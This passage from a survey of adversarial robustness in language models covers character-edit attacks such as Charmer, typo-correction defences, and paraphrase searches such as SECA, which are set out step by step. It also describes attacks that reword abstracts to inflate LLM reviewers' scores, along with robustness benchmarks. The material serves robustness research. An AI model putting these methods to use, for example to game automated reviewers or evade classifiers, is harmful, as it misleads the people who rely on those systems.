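| BAE, replacement only | 66.38% | 10.10 | 1.24 | 60.13% | 10.55 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 | 50.82% | 5.24 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 | 41.89% | 8.99 |
| Charmer, fast | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 | 95.47% | 2.55 |
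| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 | – | – |

Counting edits in characters favours Charmer over the word-level methods, because replacing one long word can count as ten edits. The comparison with DeepWordBug and TextBugger is fairer, and Charmer succeeds more often than either with fewer edits. Its success rate on BERT was at least 97% on all five datasets. News stories needed the most edits, averaging 3.68.

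The success rates of the other methods depend on the version tested. BERT-Attack succeeded on only 29.9% of the news stories in these tests, but the accuracies Li and colleagues report for the same dataset imply a rate of about 89%. The two groups attacked separately trained classifiers and may also have used different settings.

An attack's running time doesn't reliably indicate how many queries it makes, because a graphics card can process many texts at once. Charmer's average of 1.47 edits corresponds to roughly 2,000 queries per sentence, and the fast version's average of 1.74 edits corresponds to about 470. In Jin and colleagues' tests on film review sentences, TextFooler needed 166. Someone who pays for each query might therefore prefer TextFooler, although Charmer finds a much smaller change.

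Charmer's most common edits insert punctuation or symbols. In one review, changing "charming" to "%harming" made BERT's answer negative, though a reader can easily guess the original word. TextFooler changed the same sentence to "it's a cutie and often afflicts journey", and BAE changed it to "it's a dark and often winding journey", which no longer expresses the same opinion. Charmer can also change the meaning, as when it replaced "likes" with "Yikes".

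Llama 2 had to classify each review as positive or negative, and Charmer could change only the review, not the question containing it. A faster version of the search first masked each token to find the ten that mattered most, then tested at most 40 places within them. This cut the time per review from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds and hardly changed the success rate. On Vicuna 7B, another chat model from 2023, the faster version succeeded on 91.89% of the reviews.

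Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a relaxation, which gives the model a weighted mixture of candidate sentences and adjusts the weights by gradient. It was somewhat faster than the search by queries, but on news stories it succeeded less often (86.94% versus 98.51%). It also needed twice as many edits.

### Typo correctors and robust encodings

An obvious defence against character edits is to repair the spelling before the classifier reads the text. Danish Pruthi and colleagues proposed a typo corrector in 2019, a separate model that guesses the intended word for each word it receives. In 2020, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed robust encodings, which group words that typos could turn into one another and give the classifier the same code for every word in a group. If a typo turns a word into another in its group, the classifier's input doesn't change.

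The designers of both defences tested them against attacks that follow the five rules in the section on edit distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer with all five rules, then removed one rule at a time. The table gives the attack success rates on film review sentences.

| Rule lifted | Typo corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| No changes to words of fewer than four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
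| No second change to the same word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No change to a word's last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| No change to a word's first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The rule about lowercase letters matters so much because it also forbids spaces. Both defences treat the text between two spaces as one word. If the search puts a space inside a word, the defence receives two fragments and repairs each separately. The corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and the robust encoding turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". The repaired text no longer contains the word that expressed the reviewer's opinion, so even a perfect classifier could misclassify it.

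Without the rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat BERT with the typo corrector, compared with 1.47 for BERT alone, so the corrector made the model slightly easier to attack in that setting.

Changes to the first or last letter defeat the robust encoding for a similar reason. The groups cover typos inside a word, so changing the first letter may put the word in another group or none. Larger groups would catch more typos but also merge more unrelated words. The existing groups already replace "acting" with "among" and "sound" with "said" in text without typos. This probably explains why the encoding lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.43% to 83.94%.

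On one small entailment dataset, the encoding reduced accuracy to 48.74%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. An attack could never change such a model's answer, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the model is also accurate on the original texts.

### Training against one kind of edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained BERT on reviews altered by either Charmer, limited to one edit, or TextGrad, which replaces words. Without this training, a single character edit made the model misclassify 64.02% of the reviews, and TextFooler succeeded on 95.16%. Training with Charmer reduced the success rate of single-character edits to 20.34% but left TextFooler's at 95.17%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by about five percentage points.

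This is probably partly because the two kinds of edit give the model different inputs. A character edit usually splits a word into rare tokens, so the training teaches the model to recognise misspelled words. TextFooler mostly substitutes whole, correctly spelled words, so learning that "%harming" means "charming" doesn't help the model recognise "cutie" as praise.

Training with TextGrad had the opposite effect. It lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.36%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 80.94%. The success rate for single character edits was 67.34%, about three points higher than without the training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training against word edits harms robustness to character edits. However, the results of their five training runs had a standard deviation of 4.87 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

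### Tests on newer models

All the results so far come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The defences are also dated. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most methods for defending text models were developed for systems such as sentence classifiers.

Later work finds that fine-tuned models, which receive further training for one task, are still easy to mislead. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of inputs to a fine-tuned BERT. Training the model on a different dataset first lowered this rate only slightly, to 66.2% or 64.1% depending on the dataset. The earlier training had a larger effect on a second attack, A2T, whose success rate of 25.4% fell to 19.0% with one dataset and rose to 33.0% with the other. Larger fine-tuned models also remain vulnerable to synonym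 replacement, according to Brucker's *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, which summarizes a 2025 attack called SCALA but gives no success rates.

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks on GPT-3.5. On reading comprehension questions, TextFooler lowered accuracy from 71.16% to 15.60% and BERT-Attack to 24.67%, while DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, lowered it only to 65.68%. The typos did more harm on a set of maths problems, where all three methods had similar effects, lowering accuracy from 72.30% to between 44.82% and 48.36%.

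Zhang and colleagues also tested their own method on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and other models from 2024. The method masks verbs and plural nouns and replaces them with words from BERT's list of suggestions, moving up or down the list to keep the similarity near a threshold. They report that it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.5% to 15.0% on school maths problems, and from 55.33% to 43.45% on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

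The maths results are hard to trust. The paper reports that GPT-4 solved only 27.5% of the unaltered problems, and that Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, solved as many as GPT-4o. These accuracies are much too low for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring. The paper also states that each test used 1,000 questions, but every accuracy on this dataset is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 questions. Changing a verb in a maths problem can also change the correct answer, and the similarity threshold of 0.80 doesn't prevent this.

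Many services for current models return only an answer, without the scores that TextFooler and Charmer need. An attacker could run the search on an open model and send the resulting text to the service, but this succeeds much less often than searching on the target model directly. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried adversarial texts made for one BERT-like model on another, the highest success rate was 55.48%, on an entailment task, and the highest on news stories was 9.77%.

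## Rewriting whole sentences

Searches that replace one word or character at a time keep the sentence's word order. People who rephrase a question often change the order too, which quickly increases the edit distance. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked people to reword sentences from film reviews so that a classifier would get them wrong. The new versions were on average 43.3 character edits from the originals. By the lower bound given earlier, more than 10⁶¹ texts are within 43 edits of a 50-character text written with 26 letters and a space, and almost all of them are gibberish. Counting words instead of characters has the same problem (see the section on edit distance).

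Methods that rewrite whole sentences use a generator, usually a language model, to propose paraphrases and a checker to test whether each one is equivalent to the original. These two components replace the limit on edits. The generator restricts the search to sentences that someone might plausibly write. Nobody can list or count the allowed texts, because they depend on what the generator tends to produce and on the checker's errors.

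### Distracting sentences, templates and rules

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage instead of paraphrasing, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and programs of the time could not reliably find the ones that preserve it. They left the question and the original passage unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", added a made-up answer, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer.

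Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this test counted the worst result over up to five versions of each passage, so occasional mistakes had a large effect on the score. With a single distracting sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2. Jia and Liang call the models' fault overstability, meaning that the models treat a sentence about something else as if it answered the question. Most of the searches in this report are designed to find the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer although the meaning is the same.

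Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to reword a sentence into a chosen grammatical form. They used more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence came from a collection of Czech-English translations, and the other was a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of both.

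The user gives the network a template that fixes only the top two levels of the sentence's structure, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One part of the network fills in the rest of the structure, and another writes the sentence. With this template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a sentiment classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the new version.

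With ten templates per sentence, at least one paraphrase misled the classifier on 41.8% of film review sentences. Translating the sentences into Czech and back, which mostly changes single words, misled it on 20.2%. Crowdworkers gave the misleading paraphrases the original label about 77% of the time, so up to a quarter of the apparent failures may come from texts whose sentiment changed or became unclear.

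Ribeiro and colleagues also paraphrased by translation, through Portuguese and French, and then looked for replacement rules that cause errors on many inputs. Replacing "?" with "??" changed 3% of a reading comprehension model's correct answers. Replacing "color" with "colour" changed 2.2% of the correct answers of a model that answers questions about pictures, and four such rules together changed more than 10%. A rule can also point to the cause of an error. Replacing "What" with "Which" caused errors in the picture model because its training data contained no questions that began with "Which".

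A person can check 20 rules much faster than thousands of sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues had experts check the rules, and they accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 for film reviews but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about pictures. The program had judged that all of these rules preserve meaning at least 90% of the time, so its automatic score was often wrong. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models, the share of correct answers that the rules could change fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews.

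### How SECA searches

In these early methods, the model's response to one paraphrase has no influence on how the program writes the next. SECA, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses the response to choose which texts to reword further. It needs three language models: the target under attack, a proposer that writes rewordings, and a checker that compares them with the original question. The attacker also chooses a wrong answer, usually the letter of the most likely wrong option. The search then runs as follows:

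1. Start with a list of N copies of the original question, and record the original as the best text so far.
2. Ask the proposer for M rewordings of each text on the list.
3. Run the target on each rewording and compute the log-probability of the wrong answer. Discard every rewording that doesn't beat the best text so far.
4. Ask the checker whether each remaining rewording is equivalent to the original question, and discard the ones it rejects.
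5. Put the survivors in a pool with the texts already on the list. The N texts with the highest log-probabilities become the new list, and the top one becomes the new best text.
6. Go back to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.

Liang and colleagues set both N and M to 3, which gives nine rewordings per round and at most 270 per question. The example below uses invented numbers and a list of two texts, with two rewordings of each. The answer options are 4, 8, 12 and 24, and the goal of the search is to make the model answer "B" (8).

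| Text | Log-probability of "B" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" (original) | −6.0 | Stays in the pool |
| "Solve 24 = 2p for p." | −6.4 | Dropped in step 3 |
| "Which value of p makes 2p equal 24?" | −5.1 | Accepted |
| "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" | −3.9 | Accepted |
| "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?" | −0.1 | Rejected by the checker |

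The new list contains the two accepted rewordings. The best log-probability rises from −6.0 to −3.9, so the probability of "B" rises from about 0.25% to 2%. The last text scores by far the highest because "B" is the right answer to it. Without the checker, the search would have chosen this text and counted a correct answer as a failure.

The best score can't fall from one round to the next, because the current texts stay in the pool and the search always keeps the highest-scoring one. The search needs no gradient, since it only ranks texts by a number obtained from running the target. The proposer supplies the changes that would otherwise come from a gradient. SECA can therefore attack a commercial model that returns log-probabilities but whose weights are private.

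The search saves money by checking only the rewordings that beat the best text so far. It constantly calls the proposer, GPT-4.1 Nano, which is cheap, while the checker, GPT-4.1 Mini, is stronger and more expensive. The checker always compares a rewording with the original question, even if the proposer started from a later version. Otherwise, small shifts in meaning could add up over 30 rounds without any single step looking wrong.

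The search discards rewordings that are good but not the best. In the next round of the example, it would drop a rewording that scores −4.5, even though that score beats the second text on the list. A beam search would keep this rewording, which might lead to a better one. The proposer can also repeat the same few sentences, so each request uses a randomly chosen verb and style, such as "recast" and "nuanced".

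### Results on multiple-choice questions

Liang and colleagues tested SECA on seven models with 30 tries per question, using the 347 MMLU questions and the definition of success described earlier. GCG, which optimises meaningless tokens, takes much longer to run, so they compared it with SECA on subsets of 218 questions and only three open models.

| Model | Original question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
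| Llama 3 3B | 48.20% | 80.29% | 6.26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.52% | 81.24% | 9.86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.19% | 36.86% | 0.57% |

GCG does worse than the unchanged question because its meaningless tokens make the wrong answer less likely at first, and 300 steps of search don't reverse that drop. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GCG, which tested only 32 candidates per step, or 9,600 in total, against 128,000 in the typical run described earlier. A larger search might have reversed more of the drop.

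Liang and colleagues list success rates by subject with one try and with 30 tries. The next table gives the averages over the 16 subjects for four of the models.

| Model | Original, 1 try | Reworded, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | under 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

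For Llama 3 3B, much of the 81% comes from repeated tries. GPT-4o mini almost never fails on the original questions, even in 30 tries, but it fails on 18% of the reworded ones on the first try. The single-try figures are closer to what a user would experience, though a user would be unlikely to choose the worst of up to 270 wordings.

The log-probability of the wrong answer rose by an average of about 2 for Llama 3 3B, which multiplies the probability by roughly 7, and by about 8 for GPT-4o mini, which multiplies it by roughly 3,000. GPT-4o mini still failed less often because it started with far lower probabilities for wrong answers. For most models other than the two Llama 3 models, the gains were smallest in a few subjects that mainly test knowledge, such as law and philosophy. Questions that need reasoning were easier to attack.

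The rewordings that SECA found were longer than the originals in most subjects and used a more varied vocabulary in nearly all subjects. Liang and colleagues suggest that elaborate wording obscures the point of a question. The evidence for this is weak, because they compared these rewordings only with the original questions, not with rewordings that failed to mislead the model. Those were probably longer too, since the proposer was instructed to use styles such as "creative", "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich".

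### How many rewordings keep the meaning

Liang and colleagues report a meaning error of 0.00 for SECA on all three models in the comparison with GCG. This is weak evidence that the rewordings kept the original meaning, because the same checker filtered them during the search and scored the results. A rewording that it wrongly accepted in the search would normally pass again.

Their comparison of the checker with two human annotators is a better test. The checker accepted every pair of questions that either annotator considered equivalent, so its recall was perfect. Its precision was 0.774 against one annotator and 0.677 against the other. These figures are consistent with the checker accepting 31 of 52 pairs, of which the first annotator rejected seven and the second rejected ten. The annotators therefore judged 23% and 32% of the accepted rewordings not equivalent to the original.

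If the same shares applied to the successful attacks, SECA's success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B would fall from 36.86% to between 25% and 29%, still more than twice the rate for the original questions. On Llama 3 3B it would fall to between 54% and 62%, not far above the 48.20% for the originals. The correction is harsh in one respect, because Llama would have failed many of the questions with invalid rewordings anyway in 30 tries. It may be too mild in another, because the search favours high scores and a rewording that makes the wrong option correct will score very high. Invalid texts may therefore be more common among successful attacks than among accepted rewordings in general.

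It is sometimes hard to judge whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of a question. In one example, the search changes "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" to "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The rewrite drops "wild" and adds "modern", and a strict reader could object to both changes. But the right answer stays the same if only one of the four options is an ancestor of maize.

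People also disagree with each other about equivalence. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) measures agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 for whether a rewrite was coherent, but only 0.610 for whether it kept the meaning. SECA's checker had kappas of 0.735 and 0.629 with the two annotators, so some of its apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

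The same paper warns that a language model may be too lenient when it judges rewrites by a related model, so it adds two similarity measures based on other models, though these can't establish equivalence by themselves. The warning also applies to SECA, whose proposer and checker both belong to the GPT-4.1 family.

### Searching without probabilities

SECA's score depends on knowing where the answer will appear and on having the model's probabilities. A model that reasons in writing first may give its answer after any number of tokens, and many services don't report probabilities. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) avoids both problems with a version of SECA that scores the target's written answer. A judge model checks the answer for five kinds of fault, and the search keeps the equivalent rewording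 whose answer has the most faults. The fault count guides the search less than a log-probability would, since all rewordings tie until one causes a visible fault.

The task is to answer a question from a supplied document. The search can reword the question but can't change the document, and it succeeds if the model's answer no longer agrees with the document. The table gives success rates for three commercial models on three sets of questions. The documents in the last set deliberately contradict common knowledge.

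| Model | Financial documents | General topics | False documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |

The high rates in the last column partly reflect which source the model relies on. If a document gives a false date and the model answers with the true one, the study counts this as a failure. That is reasonable for a system meant to report what a document contains, but such a failure doesn't mean the model has said something false about the world.

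Sharma and colleagues also compared rewording with word replacement on five small open models. They adapted GCG and AutoDAN, two searches from work on refusals, to replace words in the question with suggestions from BERT. Of the two, only GCG used gradients. GCG succeeded on at most 27% of the questions in any set and AutoDAN on at most 11%, while the version of SECA that uses probabilities succeeded on 15% to 61%. Many of these failures were refusals, because the searches used "Unable to answer" as their target answer.

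The comparison favours SECA because SECA checks equivalence during the search. GCG and AutoDAN use only a cosine threshold while searching, so the stricter check at the end can reject their best result. Still, the low rates fit the earlier finding that strict rules leave few words to choose from. A method that can restructure the whole sentence has many more valid options.

Two people checked the study's equivalence judge on 150 examples. Their agreement with it was similar to that for SECA's checker, with kappas of 0.680 and 0.639. Differences of a few points between models or methods mean little. The paper reports a sample of 100 questions per set, but every accuracy for the commercial models is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions.

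### Showing the writer earlier scores

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* rewords the abstracts of scientific papers and, unlike SECA, gives the model that writes the rewordings feedback on how well they did. In each round, a language model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract, and the reviewing model scores the paper with each of them. The language model then receives all eight paraphrases with their scores and tries to write better ones. After 32 rounds, the search returns the best paraphrase from any round.

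A paper's score varies between reviews, so the search averages eight reviews for each paraphrase, for a total of 2,048 reviews per paper. The search discards a paraphrase if its BERTScore similarity to the original is below 0.85 or its perplexity is more than 1.2 times the original's.

The reviewing models followed the instructions of five conferences. On the ten-point scale of ICLR, a machine learning conference, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the set-up. The same number of ordinary paraphrases, written without feedback, raised it only to 4.6. The study used only papers that the reviewing models had scored in the lower half of the scale, and such papers tend to score higher when reviewed again. The ordinary paraphrases had the same advantage, so it can't explain why the search raised scores more than they did.

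The gains partly carried over to other models. Before the search, papers averaged 2.7 across the five conferences. Afterwards, they averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 when the model that guided the search also gave the final score, and between 3.2 and 3.8 when a different model did. Paraphrasing the abstract again before the review removed some of the gain, which suggests that the gain came partly from particular wordings that suit these models and partly from a generally better style.

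A paper has no single correct score, so these results are harder to interpret than a wrong answer to an arithmetic question. Reviewers may reasonably score a paper slightly higher for a clearer abstract. But the search changed only the abstract, and the human ratings described earlier suggest that it usually kept the meaning, so a rise of one or two points is hard to justify.

### Human and model attackers

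The results so far depend on what a language model tends to write when asked for a paraphrase. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 with people at attacking a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. Both groups received the same instructions and had to reword a story until the classifier changed its label, while keeping the meaning and roughly the length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's confidence after each one.

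| Task | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make a deceptive story look truthful | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a truthful story look deceptive | 4.2% | 52.2% |

People misled the classifier on half of the truthful stories, so Llama 3.3's low success rate reflected its own limits as a writer. Someone who had tested only with Llama might have concluded that the classifier's judgements of these stories were very robust. A search that relies on one language model for its rewordings can miss failures in the same way, however many rounds it runs.

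The model's rewrites had similar features whichever label was the target. They used more complex sentences, more words for things seen or heard and fewer words about thinking, all of which the classifier tended to associate with truth. People adapted their rewrites to the target label, adding words about thinking and removing sensory detail when they wanted a story to look deceptive.

Pfründer and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 paraphrase the stories without mentioning the classifier. These paraphrases made 35.4% of the deceptive stories look truthful, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when the prompt stated the goal. About two thirds of the first-attempt success therefore came from rewording alone. A study that doesn't compare its search results with ordinary paraphrases can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of rewording.

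People's rewrites preserved meaning less well than the model's. Independent raters judged how well each rewritten story followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. The model's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the people's scored worse, so the study excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human attempts. A short summary leaves out most of a story's details, so a rewrite could drop or change several of them and still score well.

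## How much current models lose under small changes of wording

A model that loses almost no accuracy when its questions are reworded at random may still lose a great deal when a search chooses the wording. In the invented example below, a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and in three rewordings that keep the meaning. A search then looks for a wording of each question that the model answers incorrectly.

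| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Worst of the four | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
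| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise. The average accuracy is the mean of Y_ij over all questions and wordings, here 15/20 = 75%. The worst-variant accuracy counts a question only if the model gets every wording of it right:

(1/n) Σ_i min_j Y_ij

This is 40% in the example. Accuracy under search is the share of questions the model still answers correctly after the search, which is 20% in the example.

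Accuracy is 60% when every question uses the single rewording with the lowest overall accuracy. This is higher than the worst-variant accuracy because different questions fail under different wordings, which is common in practice. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, so one phrasing was rarely the worst for all examples.

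Averages can also hide losses. Rewording 1 leaves the accuracy at 80% because the model now gets question 3 wrong but question 5 right. An attack success rate is measured only on the four questions the model got right at first, and one of those is now wrong, so the rate would be 25%.

Testing random rewordings can only underestimate the damage a perfect search could do with the same permitted texts. If one permitted wording in a thousand causes a failure, a random sample of ten has a 1% chance of including it. A real search can also miss that wording, and a poor search may find fewer failures than random sampling.

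### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test of fixed, unoptimised changes is by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta whose current version dates from October 2026. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, maths, logic and common misconceptions, and gave them to two commercial models and six open ones. The changes fall into four groups:

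- word-level changes, such as typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words;
- padding with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
- augmentation with a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase;
- paraphrases by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

Some of these changes are not small. With the default settings, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo.

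Romanou and colleagues treat a change as preserving meaning if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes (typos, missing words, merged words and split words) and rejected only five, so 99.8% passed. A change could fail by splitting a phrase such as "greater than" in a way that altered the question's logic. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 rejected so few examples, the experts probably rejected most of the ones in dispute, and the true share of examples that kept their meaning may be closer to 94%.

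The table shows accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it fell under the most harmful change in each group. All figures are averages over the six tests, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
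| Qwen 3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Putting quotation marks around prompts caused the largest drop in accuracy, about 21 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the test. Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by about a point or less, and it raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may make questions easier by standardising their language. If so, the paraphrasing results understate the effect of the wordings people use.

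GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.66 points under paraphrase (95% interval 0.69 to 12.35), though its losses varied widely between tests. It ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scored below even Qwen 3 4B on the original questions. These results are weak evidence about GPT-5 with its normal reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models have since appeared.

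The changes affect some models more than others, so they can change the models' ranking. A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this includes swaps between two models with similar scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes, but only 0.63 for added line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks.

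Romanou and colleagues found that making two changes to a prompt usually lowered accuracy more than making one. Some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result. The researchers tested pairs on only this model and benchmark.

### Separating difficulty from wording

A model's results vary because some questions are harder than others and because the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. If D stands for the question and P for the change of wording, then

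Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the variance between the questions' average scores, and the second is the average variance within a question. In the five-question example, the average scores over the four wordings are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.075 comes from difficulty and 0.1125 from wording, so wording accounts for 60%. Romanou and colleagues call wording's share of the variance the brittleness score. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

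A model can have a high brittleness score without losing much accuracy. If it correctly answers nine out of ten wordings of every question, its accuracy is 90% but its brittleness score is 100%, because no question is harder for it than any other. The score also depends on which wording changes the test includes.

Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that models have become similarly competent on these tests, which leaves wording as the main difference. Another possible explanation for GPQA is that models often guess, and a guess can easily change with the wording.

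The study ran each prompt only once. If a model chooses its answers partly at random, some would change even with identical wording, and the brittleness score counts these changes as sensitivity to wording. The random changes tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of questions, so they affect the variance shares more than they affect the average drops.

### How much comes from the scoring

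When Llama 3.1 8B had a few worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 33.13% to 10.67%. Guessing on these tests would give roughly 20% to 25%, so many answers were probably missing or in the wrong format. The scoring program accepted only a letter inside a particular tag.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raise the same doubt. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 70B solved only 53.75% of the unaltered problems, and adding a persona or similar text raised this by 11.83 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same model solved 95% of a small sample of unaltered problems. Brittlebench probably failed to count many right answers because of its prompt or scoring.

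On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's success rate from 37.20% to 0.92%. Most of the failures occurred because the model copied split words such as "numbe r" into its programs, which then failed to run, rather than because it misunderstood the task.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the scoring method contributes to measured sensitivity to wording. The study ran seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. One common scoring method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a language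 model marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. Good scoring doesn't always require a language model. On a maths test, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy under different templates, but is weaker for individual questions. When people marked the answers, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and 52% did on GPQA.

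### Stable averages and changing answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual questions and maths problems and tested 13 models on them with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but the answers to individual questions changed much more often. For Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 16.9% both for the original wording and for the most frequent verdict across wordings. The two verdicts differed on 23.12% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

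GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. For 15.05% of the problems, it gave at least two different results, at least one of which must have been wrong. Its worst-variant accuracy was therefore at most about 85%, which is at least about 5 points below its average.

Rewordings that change a question's meaning make the worst-variant score look worse than it should. Faghih and colleagues used a language model and an entailment model to check whether meaning was preserved, and people agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined. If 4% of rewordings changed the question and each question had five, about 18% of the questions would include at least one invalid rewording. These errors would barely change an average score, but a worst-variant score can count a question as failed because of a single invalid rewording.

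In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed only names or the format of numbers in 677 GSM8K problems. These edits changed between 28.8% and 45.1% of the answers from three small open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Changing number formats altered more answers than changing names.

### Earlier worst-case tests

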